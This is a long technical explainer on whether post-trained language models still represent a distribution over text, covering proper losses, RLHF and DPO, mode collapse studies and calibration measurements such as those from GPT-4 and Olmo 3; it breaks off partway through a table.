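# Mode collapse and lost calibration after RLHF: do tuned language models still represent a distribution over text?

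## What does it mean to say that a language model represents a distribution over text?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Companies build chatbots from these networks in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token from the ones before it. This produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a tuned model, which answers questions and follows instructions.

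*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how a base model and a tuned model respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes on the 2009 calendar. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, replied in two sentences that Bush was president and served two terms.

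Post-training also has side effects. A tuned model's answers to the same question tend to be alike, which researchers call mode collapse, and its confidence stops matching how often it is right. Researchers disagree about what these changes show. Some think the tuned model no longer represents a distribution over text, others think it represents a different distribution, and others think only the outputs have changed and the old distribution is still somewhere inside the model. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing what the network computes and what its training favours.

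### From next tokens to whole texts

The network outputs probabilities for one token at a time, but these fix a probability for any text, by multiplication:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5. The continuation "Paris." has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A special token marks the end of a text, so if texts have a maximum length, the probabilities of all possible texts, computed this way, add up to 1. One can compute the probability of a given text or draw samples token by token, but the full distribution is too large to write out, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 texts of twenty tokens.

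In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss called cross-entropy. At each position the loss is −log of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Why should this lead to accurate frequencies and not just to bold guesses? Take a context that continues with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" 30% of the time, and let q be the model's probability for "yes". Its average loss, with natural logarithms, is

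−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The expected loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7 and 0.693 at an even split of q = 0.5. It is higher still at q = 0.9 (0.765) and q = 0.99 (1.389), because putting so much probability on the common answer makes the loss very large in the three cases in ten where "no" follows. The derivative is zero only at q = 0.7.

Statisticians call such a loss proper because its average is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves this for any two-outcome case. Some natural scores are not proper. For example, if "yes" came 70% of the time, and a model that gave "yes" probability q scored q points when "yes" came and 1 − q points when "no" came, its average score would be 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q is 1, so the model would score best by giving "yes" a probability of 1 instead of the true 0.7.

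Cross-entropy is not the only proper loss, but *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is essentially the only one that depends solely on the probability of what occurred. Computing it therefore doesn't require a sum over those 10^94 alternatives. The paper also explains that if every next-token probability is right, their products are right too, so the model assigns the correct probability to every text. This holds at the minimum of the loss, and a real network, with limited size and data, may remain some way above it.

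### How post-training changes the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the training text. Developers train the model on prompts paired with answers they would like it to give. The loss normally counts only the tokens of the answer, so SFT doesn't train the model to predict what users write. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 examples at this stage, and the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million. Because the loss is still proper, the target of SFT is the frequencies of answers in the chosen set. If those answers are all in one style, a model that writes only in that style is matching the target accurately.

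Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives up imitating fixed answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. This is a second network that gives each answer a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores mean an even chance; a lead of one point means 73%. The language model then generates answers of its own, the reward model gives each whole answer a single score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Researchers in this field call the language model a policy, a rule for choosing outputs, but formally a policy is still a probability distribution over answers. What the algorithm tries to maximize is

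average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

Here KL measures how far the model has moved from the starting model, and β sets how large the penalty is for moving. The objective depends on the frequencies of text only through the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the same kind of comparisons and does without a separate reward model. For each of the two answers it takes the probability under the model in training and divides it by the probability under the starting model. The loss is

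−log σ(β × (log ratio of preferred answer − log ratio of rejected answer))

With β = 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the ratios, it can also fall when both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one's falls by a larger factor. Lambert reports that this is common. The lost probability must then go to answers that nobody compared.

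Many current training recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the model's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, rather than from human preferences.

### Measuring spread, distance and confidence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The 70/30 context has an entropy of 0.611, equal to the lowest loss above. Entropy is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. An even split has an entropy of 0.693, and a certain outcome has 0. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. For a perfect predictor of the 70/30 context it is 1.84, slightly less than the 2 for an even choice between two options.

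*Mode collapse* is a looser term. The post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* defines it as a large rise in the model's confidence in its outputs and a fall in their entropy. An early report of it, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), drew partly on requests for random numbers. Whether a model has collapsed depends largely on what one counts as an outcome, since a model that tells one joke in fifty wordings has high entropy over strings but zero entropy over jokes.

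Temperature is a setting that the user or developer chooses when sampling. It raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The 70/30 split becomes about 84/16 at T = 0.5 and about 60/40 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the most likely token is always chosen. Temperature changes the spread of a model's outputs without changing its parameters, so comparing the spread of two models' outputs means little unless both run at the same temperature.

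KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

If P is the true 70/30 split and Q is a model's 90/10 split, the divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.154, which is the extra loss from overconfidence calculated above (0.765 − 0.611). Swapping P and Q gives 0.116. The direction can matter much more than this. If a tuned model always outputs "yes" where its starting model had 70/30, then KL(tuned ‖ starting) is only 0.357, while KL(starting ‖ tuned) is infinite. Pretraining uses KL(data ‖ model), which becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to text that occurs. The RLHF penalty uses KL(tuned ‖ starting), so dropping an option altogether adds only a modest, finite penalty.

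A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be correct. For a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the token A, B, C or D. Confidence is harder to measure for open questions, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers, groups them by meaning and uses the share of the largest group as the confidence.

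Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the comparison down to one number. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 48 of the first 60 are right, their accuracy is 80%, ten points below the model's confidence. If 24 of the other 40 are right, their accuracy is 60%, which matches the model's confidence. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

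A low ECE does not show that a model's individual probabilities are right. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% on every question in a set, when the true rate is 90% for half of the questions and 50% for the rest. Its ECE is zero because the true rate averages 70% across the set, but its probability is wrong for every question.

### The model as a faithful predictor

One view is that training with a proper loss on a huge body of text produces a faithful predictor of text with no goals of its own. The best-known statement of this view is "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted imagined systems into agents, which pursue a goal; genies, which carry out orders; and oracles, which answer questions. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* recounts janus's argument that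 models like GPT are none of these.

In janus's account, a language model is a fixed rule for how a text continues, much as the laws of physics are for the world. A scheming villain in the output evolves under the model's rule, but the scheme belongs to the villain, not the model. The argument is based on the loss function. When the continuation is uncertain, cross-entropy favours spreading the probability, whereas a system that maximizes a payoff has no general reason to spread its choices. Pretraining also never scores the consequences of text the model has generated, so it does not directly train the model to steer events.

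Sampling from a language model produces text one token at a time, but this doesn't imply that the network internally repeats the process that produced such text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points to web pages that list the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the text is given the product first and would have to factor it, which is harder.

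The argument in janus's essay concerns models trained on predictive loss, and the essay leaves open what RLHF does to them. A generative model and a policy are formally the same mathematical object, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a generative model should capture a diverse range of samples, while a policy should choose the best action.

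### Four things the claim can mean

The weakest claim one can make in calling a language model a distribution over text is that its outputs are normalized, meaning they are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The network's last step guarantees this whatever the parameters are. A network with random parameters meets this condition, and so does a model that gives one answer to everything, so mode collapse doesn't contradict the claim.

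A language model is usually said to represent a distribution over text if its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the kind of text it was trained on. Almost every long context occurs only once, so researchers can't check this by counting continuations. They rely instead on the model's loss on new text and its calibration across many contexts. A model that matches the text can still be wrong about facts. If 40% of writers repeat a myth, the model will give the myth a probability of 40% and do badly when scored against the correct answers.

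If text splits 70/30 in some context and the tuned model has collapsed to 99/1, that is enough to show that the model doesn't match the frequencies of text there. The comparison requires the same context, however. Chat software wraps the user's words in special marker tokens that ordinary web pages don't contain, so it is less clear which frequencies the model should match after those markers.

One could instead claim that a tuned model matches some other target, such as the distribution of answers in an SFT set. Another possible target comes from Korbak and colleagues, who show that the optimum of the RLHF objective is the starting distribution with each text's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled to sum to 1. Collapse alone is not evidence against such a match, because the target may itself be sharply peaked. But any tuned model fits this formula if r is defined as β × log(tuned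 probability / starting probability), as long as the starting model gives no text a probability of zero. (DPO is built on this identity.) So the claim is informative only if the target is fixed beforehand, from the reward model and β that the developers used.

Finally, the claim may be that the frequencies of text are recoverable, meaning that they can be computed from the model's internal state, whatever its outputs look like. This claim also needs a restriction, because retraining on the original corpus would restore the frequencies in any sufficiently large network. Recovery must therefore take much less data and compute than training from scratch. A model that gives repetitive answers may or may not meet this standard, and the only way to find out is to attempt the recovery.

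### Three readings of the change

According to the reweighting reading, the tuned model still represents a distribution, which is the base model's distribution shifted towards rewarded text. Korbak and colleagues describe the shift as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This reading predicts that tuning won't change the relative odds of two answers that get the same reward. If the base model produces one of them three times as often as the other, the tuned model should too.

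On the hidden-knowledge reading, only the outputs narrowed, and the base distribution can still be recovered. A procedure that needs little compute, such as changing the prompt, rescaling the probabilities or briefly retraining the model, would support this reading if it restored the base model's probabilities on contexts not used to design it. There is some reason to expect this. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, on which post-training mostly amplifies valuable behaviours already present in the base model, but expects it to hold only for lighter post-training recipes. Post-training took about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek's R1, and the share has been growing for frontier models, so findings about older chat models may not apply to newer ones.

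The loss reading is that post-training erased part of the base distribution. Evidence for it would be that strong recovery methods of several kinds fail, and that relearning the material takes about as much data as teaching it to a network that never had it. A single failed method is weak evidence, since a better one might have worked. If any method cleanly recovers the material, the loss reading is false for that material.

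Some of these readings are compatible. Reweighting describes the model's outputs, while hidden knowledge and loss describe what remains in its parameters. If reweighting held exactly and the rewards were known, dividing out the factor e^(r/β) would recover the base distribution, except where training had pushed a probability so close to zero that it was lost to rounding error. Hidden knowledge and loss conflict only when applied to the same material. A model might keep a recoverable distribution over common first names but lose the spelling habits of a small online forum.

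## How much variety do tuned models lose, and at which stage of training?

### An early case and its correction

In a 2022 post written at Conjecture, janus compared OpenAI's davinci, the base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a tuned model. Janus took the name "mode collapse" from a common problem with generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator.

One of the prompts was "Are bugs real?" At a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to this question, and it often assigned single tokens a probability above 99%. The replies from davinci varied far more. When janus changed words in the middle of a reply and let text-davinci-002 continue, the text usually adapted to the change for a while and then returned to the same ending, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real.

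When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a small peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a large peak at 97. Other wordings moved the peak, often to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from 10% to 70%. People don't choose numbers evenly either, so janus also tried prompts in which a speaker reports the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002's distribution was still lopsided, towards the highest number. But when the prompt looked like a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci did. The collapse therefore depended on the context and was most common in prompts that looked like questions or instructions.

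janus blamed RLHF, then learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model, and added a correction. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given the top mark of 7 out of 7. Those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, so some of the habits may have started in a model that OpenAI did train with RLHF.

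The follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. After commenters objected to the use of davinci as the base model, the post switched to code-davinci-002, from which OpenAI had built both tuned models. The peak at 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. The three models did not rank consistently by entropy across four prompts asking for random numbers, and on one further prompt the base model had the lowest entropy. The post concluded that the collapse came more from fine-tuning on selected samples than from RLHF, and suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps entropy near the base model's.

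This evidence is thin. OpenAI's interface didn't return the probabilities of all the numbers, so the post could give only a range for each entropy. One commenter also objected that a model's entropy can be normal at every token even when all its stories end in a wedding party, as one RLHF model's did. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's. The two posts still show that a model can collapse without RLHF, but they couldn't show the cause because OpenAI hadn't released the training data or the checkpoints between stages.

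### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Kirk and colleagues published an early comparison of training stages in 2023. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), they found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries, both within and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three were checkpoints from the Tülu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, though 7 was somewhat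 more common. The tuned models gave 7 far more often, and their χ² divergence from a uniform distribution was roughly ten times the base model's, or more. Of the tuned models, Llama-Instruct was furthest from uniform, giving 7 most of the time, and the SFT model was closest.

An even spread is the right answer to the prompt, but people also say 7 too often when asked for a random number, so a model that matched human text perfectly might do badly on this test. The gap between the base model and the tuned ones is more informative, and it is large even though the models had slightly different prompt formats.

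When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the overall counts of each number were much more even, but every tuned model's sequences most often had no repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base model's sequences most often had three.

The models also played games against an opponent that could read their probabilities. In hide and seek, the model picks a hiding place and the opponent searches the place the model is most likely to pick. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and hiding at random would give +71.4. At 70 billion parameters, the base model scored +51.0, the SFT model +6.2, and the other three between −30 and −38. In rock paper scissors, where random play scores 0, the base model scored −15.0, the SFT model −21.3 and Llama-Instruct −50.1. The SFT model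 came second in three of the four combinations of game and size, and Llama-Instruct came second in the other.

In a small poetry contest, human judges picked a poem by the base model as the most original on all four topics, the most pleasant on none, and the best overall on one. Across the poems, overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems over original ones. The contest had only 15 poems per topic, so this is weak evidence.

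### How alike are answers to open questions?

Random numbers are an unusual request. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, instead collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 of them as a test set. They sampled 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. A top-p of 0.9 means that each token is drawn from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction as vectors and near 0 if they are unrelated.

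In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, score between 0.1 and 0.2, well below 0.8, but they note that this only gives a sense of the scale. Two answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if they make different points. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of the pairs above 0.8. Pairs of answers in the original study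 passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the measure explains some of the reported sameness but not all of it. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, so it isn't known how much of the remainder is unusual.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers of 25 models seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, which made the weaver less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In data that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, rivers made up 90.2% and weaving 3.3%. The answers have one dominant idea and many rarer ones, so they are arguably more concentrated than two clusters would be. Time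 was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

To find where variety disappears, one needs checkpoints from every stage of training. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released these along with the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model:

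- **Think** (three checkpoints) went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million worked answers with written-out reasoning, generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, known as its teachers.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) went through the same stages and answers without reasoning first. Its SFT data, about 2.2 million examples, came from a wider range of sources.
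- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

Karouzos and colleagues gave these models 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and contested questions of value, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. They removed the written reasoning and compared the final answers. They measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance between answers, which is 1 minus the similarity. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

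| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with about the same variety but lose it at different stages. After SFT, Instruct has 38% less variety than the base model, but its SFT run started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. SFT on Instruct's broader data therefore raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, and DPO then cut it to 39%.

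The effect of DPO also depended on the starting point. It removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left. This also fits the results of West and Potts, whose SFT model, trained on the broad Tülu 3 data, usually stayed closest to the base model. The losses vary with the data, but the Olmo 3 lines also differ in other ways, including their starting checkpoints and answer format, so the comparison can't isolate the data as the cause.

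What the models lost was mostly variety in meaning. On the story-writing task, variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in Think while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied phrases to tell more similar stories. Over all tasks, the effective number of different answers among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. (An effective number of 2 means as much variety as two equally common, unrelated answers.)

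But embedding distance can miss disagreement between answers. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, Think lost 78% of its variety by this measure. Karouzos and colleagues also ran a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, and it still found more contradiction than agreement between Think's answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think was giving a range of opinions or was incoherent. The classifier no longer found more contradiction than agreement between Instruct's answers.

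All these samples used a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens every distribution but has the largest effect on already peaked ones. Suppose a base model splits 70/30 between two answers and a tuned model splits 95/5. At a temperature of 1, two samples from the base model differ 42% of the time and two from the tuned model differ 9.5% of the time, so the tuned model keeps 23% of the base model's variety. At 0.6, the splits become about 80/20 and 99.3/0.7. Two samples then differ 32% and 1.5% of the time, and the tuned model seems to keep only 5%.

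Karouzos and colleagues checked the base model at its recommended settings, a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7, and found that their own settings had lowered its variety by 11% on average. They didn't repeat the check for the tuned models, where the example suggests temperature would matter most. The losses could be smaller at a temperature of 1, but they are unlikely to vanish, since Jiang and colleagues found very similar answers at that temperature.

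The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models improved little, and a model that has barely changed will naturally keep its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and about 93% for Think. A language model acting as judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

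One version, trained for longer on code, did learn to solve about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Its outputs as a whole were as varied as the base model's, but its correct solutions were less varied (an embedding distance of 0.071, against 0.123 for the base model). The base model solved few of these problems, so the comparison of correct solutions is rough. The study also provides little evidence about RLHF in the strict sense, because the reinforcement learning in Think and Instruct used verifiable rewards. The section on the objective below discusses why maximizing a reward would narrow outputs.

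### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured the variety of all 16 samples, then of the correct ones alone. If the drop from the base model to a tuned model is just as large among correct answers, removing errors doesn't explain the drop.

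The share of the drop in variety that remained among correct answers depended on the task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP (short programming problems), and less than 10% on HumanEval. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because one can measure variety among correct answers only on problems with at least two of them, which leaves out many hard problems for the base model.

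Narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less useful. This common way to improve accuracy samples many answers and takes the most frequent one. On GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was more accurate to begin with, but its 16 samples were also so alike that the other 15 added almost nothing to the first. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, majority voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

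Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, also measured variety and quality together, by running generated programs and having language models judge other text. According to Karouzos and colleagues, they found that preference-tuned models have more variety among their high-quality outputs. This finding and the Olmo 3 results can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, if the studies count variety differently. Suppose that in 16 attempts, a base model gives 2 good answers, each with a different idea, while a tuned model gives 15 good answers with 4 different ideas among them. Two good answers picked at random are more likely to differ if they come from the base model, but the tuned model produces twice as many good ideas across all 16 attempts.

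This separation is harder to make cleanly for tasks without a correct answer. On story writing, both Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety, and the judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost stories were surely bad, but it is unknown how many were good.

### Answering without reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format might make its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started the reply with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered directly. They report that this recovered no variety on any task and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights.

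Their detailed figures support this for most tasks. On GSM8K the distance between answers went from 0.051 to 0.052, and on PRISM from 0.091 to 0.102, where the base model had 0.408. But the three summarization tasks are exceptions:

| Summarization task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
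| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Suppressing the model's reasoning on TL;DR brought variety almost back to the base level, but it also made the summaries worse. The judge model preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2% with reasoning. On CNN/DailyMail, the rate fell from 97.8% to 49.6%. Some of the added variety may therefore come from bad summaries, and Karouzos and colleagues didn't separate good summaries from bad ones on these tasks. Suppressing the reasoning can bring back variety, although it brought back little or none on the other twelve tasks.

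### Why it matters that SFT can cause collapse

SFT still uses a proper loss, so a model that collapses at this stage may have accurately learned a narrow distribution rather than stopped representing one. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large drop in variety in Think to its two teachers, which come from related lines of training and give similar answers that the model reproduces.

If this explanation is right, models that fit the SFT data more closely should be less varied. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They had models write stories, labelled features such as the location, genre and main character's name, and computed the entropy of the labels. In their own SFT runs, the models that gave the highest probability to held-out SFT answers wrote the least varied stories, and more training examples lowered variety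 further. Among released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models were more varied than smaller ones, but larger tuned models were generally less varied than smaller tuned ones. This may be because a larger model can fit narrow data more closely, although the released models had also gone through other kinds of post-training.

Springer and colleagues then changed what the model learns from SFT. During pretraining, they put a short description of topic and content before each document. During SFT, they included such descriptions but left them out of the loss, so the model learned how to write an answer to a given description without learning which descriptions are common in the SFT data. To answer a new prompt, the model first generates a description and then an answer that fits it. On the story test, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary tuned model and the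 base model for models with 2.5 billion parameters. Much of the collapse in the ordinary model therefore came from learning the narrow range of content in the SFT data.

The same reasoning implies that SFT on varied data should produce varied outputs. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Dividing the model's match probability by that of the target data gives a ratio that is above 1 if the model's answers vary too little and below 1 if they vary too much. For example, if the target data has a 70/30 split between two answers, its match probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model with a 90/10 split has a match probability of 0.82 and a ratio of 1.41, while a model with a 50/50 split has a match probability of 0.50 and a ratio of 0.86.

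Researchers took four small tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families and trained them further on answers to three large opinion surveys, giving the model a demographic group and a question each time. Before this training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, where 1 is the human level, so they were much too uniform. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more diverse programs than human programmers did, and both Gemma models wrote less diverse ones. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four ratios towards 1.

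More SFT data thus made models less varied in one study and brought their variety up to the human level in the other. The two results agree if SFT moves a model towards whatever distribution its data have. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far off the variety can be:

|P(two model answers coincide) − P(two target answers coincide)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

For the 90/10 model of a 70/30 target, the difference is 0.24, which is within the bound of √0.154 = 0.39. The KL divergence in this bound has the same direction as in the training loss, so a model whose loss on the target distribution is close to the minimum must also have nearly the same variety as the target.

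A model trained on little data can give answers that are too alike or too varied. Suppose the correct split between two answers is 70/30, and one training run gives 90/10 while another gives 50/50. The runs average to the correct split, but two answers from the same run match 66% of the time on average, more than the correct 58%. Random error between runs therefore makes answers too alike on average. Systematic error can do the opposite, for example if every run starts from an even spread and hasn't moved far from it. One of the Qwen models began close to the human level of variety on the surveys, gave answers that were far too alike after a little fine-tuning (a ratio of 2.22 on one survey), and then recovered as it saw more data.

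All this makes it plausible that Think collapses at SFT mostly because it accurately copies narrow data, but nobody has shown this directly. Testing it would require sampling the two teachers on the same 15 tasks at temperature 1 and checking whether their answers are as similar to one another as Think's are. Even a perfect match would not explain how the teachers became so uniform. They are tuned models themselves, and reinforcement learning may have narrowed their answers before Think was trained on them. The same may have happened with the highly rated samples used to train text-davinci-002.

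## What happens to calibration, and why did the base model have it?

### GPT-4 and its exam questions

Post-training also affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. OpenAI then grouped these probabilities by size and plotted how often the answers in each group were correct. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where answers given a 30% probability are correct 30% of the time.

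The base model's points were very close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. The tuned model's ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. Post-training doesn't seem to have removed much of the model's knowledge, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of exams. OpenAI kept the details of the training secret, so we can't tell from the plots which stage changed the model's confidence.

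An ECE of 0.074 looks small partly because it averages over all four answer letters. Suppose a model on every question gives one letter 97% probability and the other three 1% each, and its first choice is right 85% of the time. The ECE for first choices alone is 0.12. The other letters are each right 5% of the time, a gap of 0.04, so the average over all four letters is only 0.06. ECEs from studies that count differently are therefore not comparable.

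Few developers have publicly repeated OpenAI's test. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the reports on nine newer releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most evidence about newer models comes from open-weight models.

### Measurements on newer models

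*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Each tuned model got the questions twice, once as the same plain text the base model saw and once inside the chat template, the marker tokens that normally surround a user's message. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models on plain text and 0.22 with the template. Most of the increase therefore comes from the change in weights rather than the template. The increase varied widely between models. With the template, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model. All six tuned models were more accurate than their base versions.

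A base model's good calibration also depends on the prompt. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) found that Llama base models seemed underconfident when they got a question without examples, because they often didn't begin their reply with an answer letter. If a model puts 20% of its probability on starting with a letter, including 14% on B, its confidence in B looks like 14%, but among replies that start with a letter it is 70%. The paper calls uncertainty about whether to start with a letter "format uncertainty" and uncertainty about which letter to choose "answer uncertainty". Five worked examples in the prompt removed most of the format uncertainty and left the base models well calibrated, but they hardly improved the calibration of the tuned models.

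The change can be larger on questions without answer options. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each model wrote its answer by always choosing the most likely token, and its confidence was the geometric mean of those tokens' probabilities. Each cell in the table gives the base model's number first and the tuned model's second.

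| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence of 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
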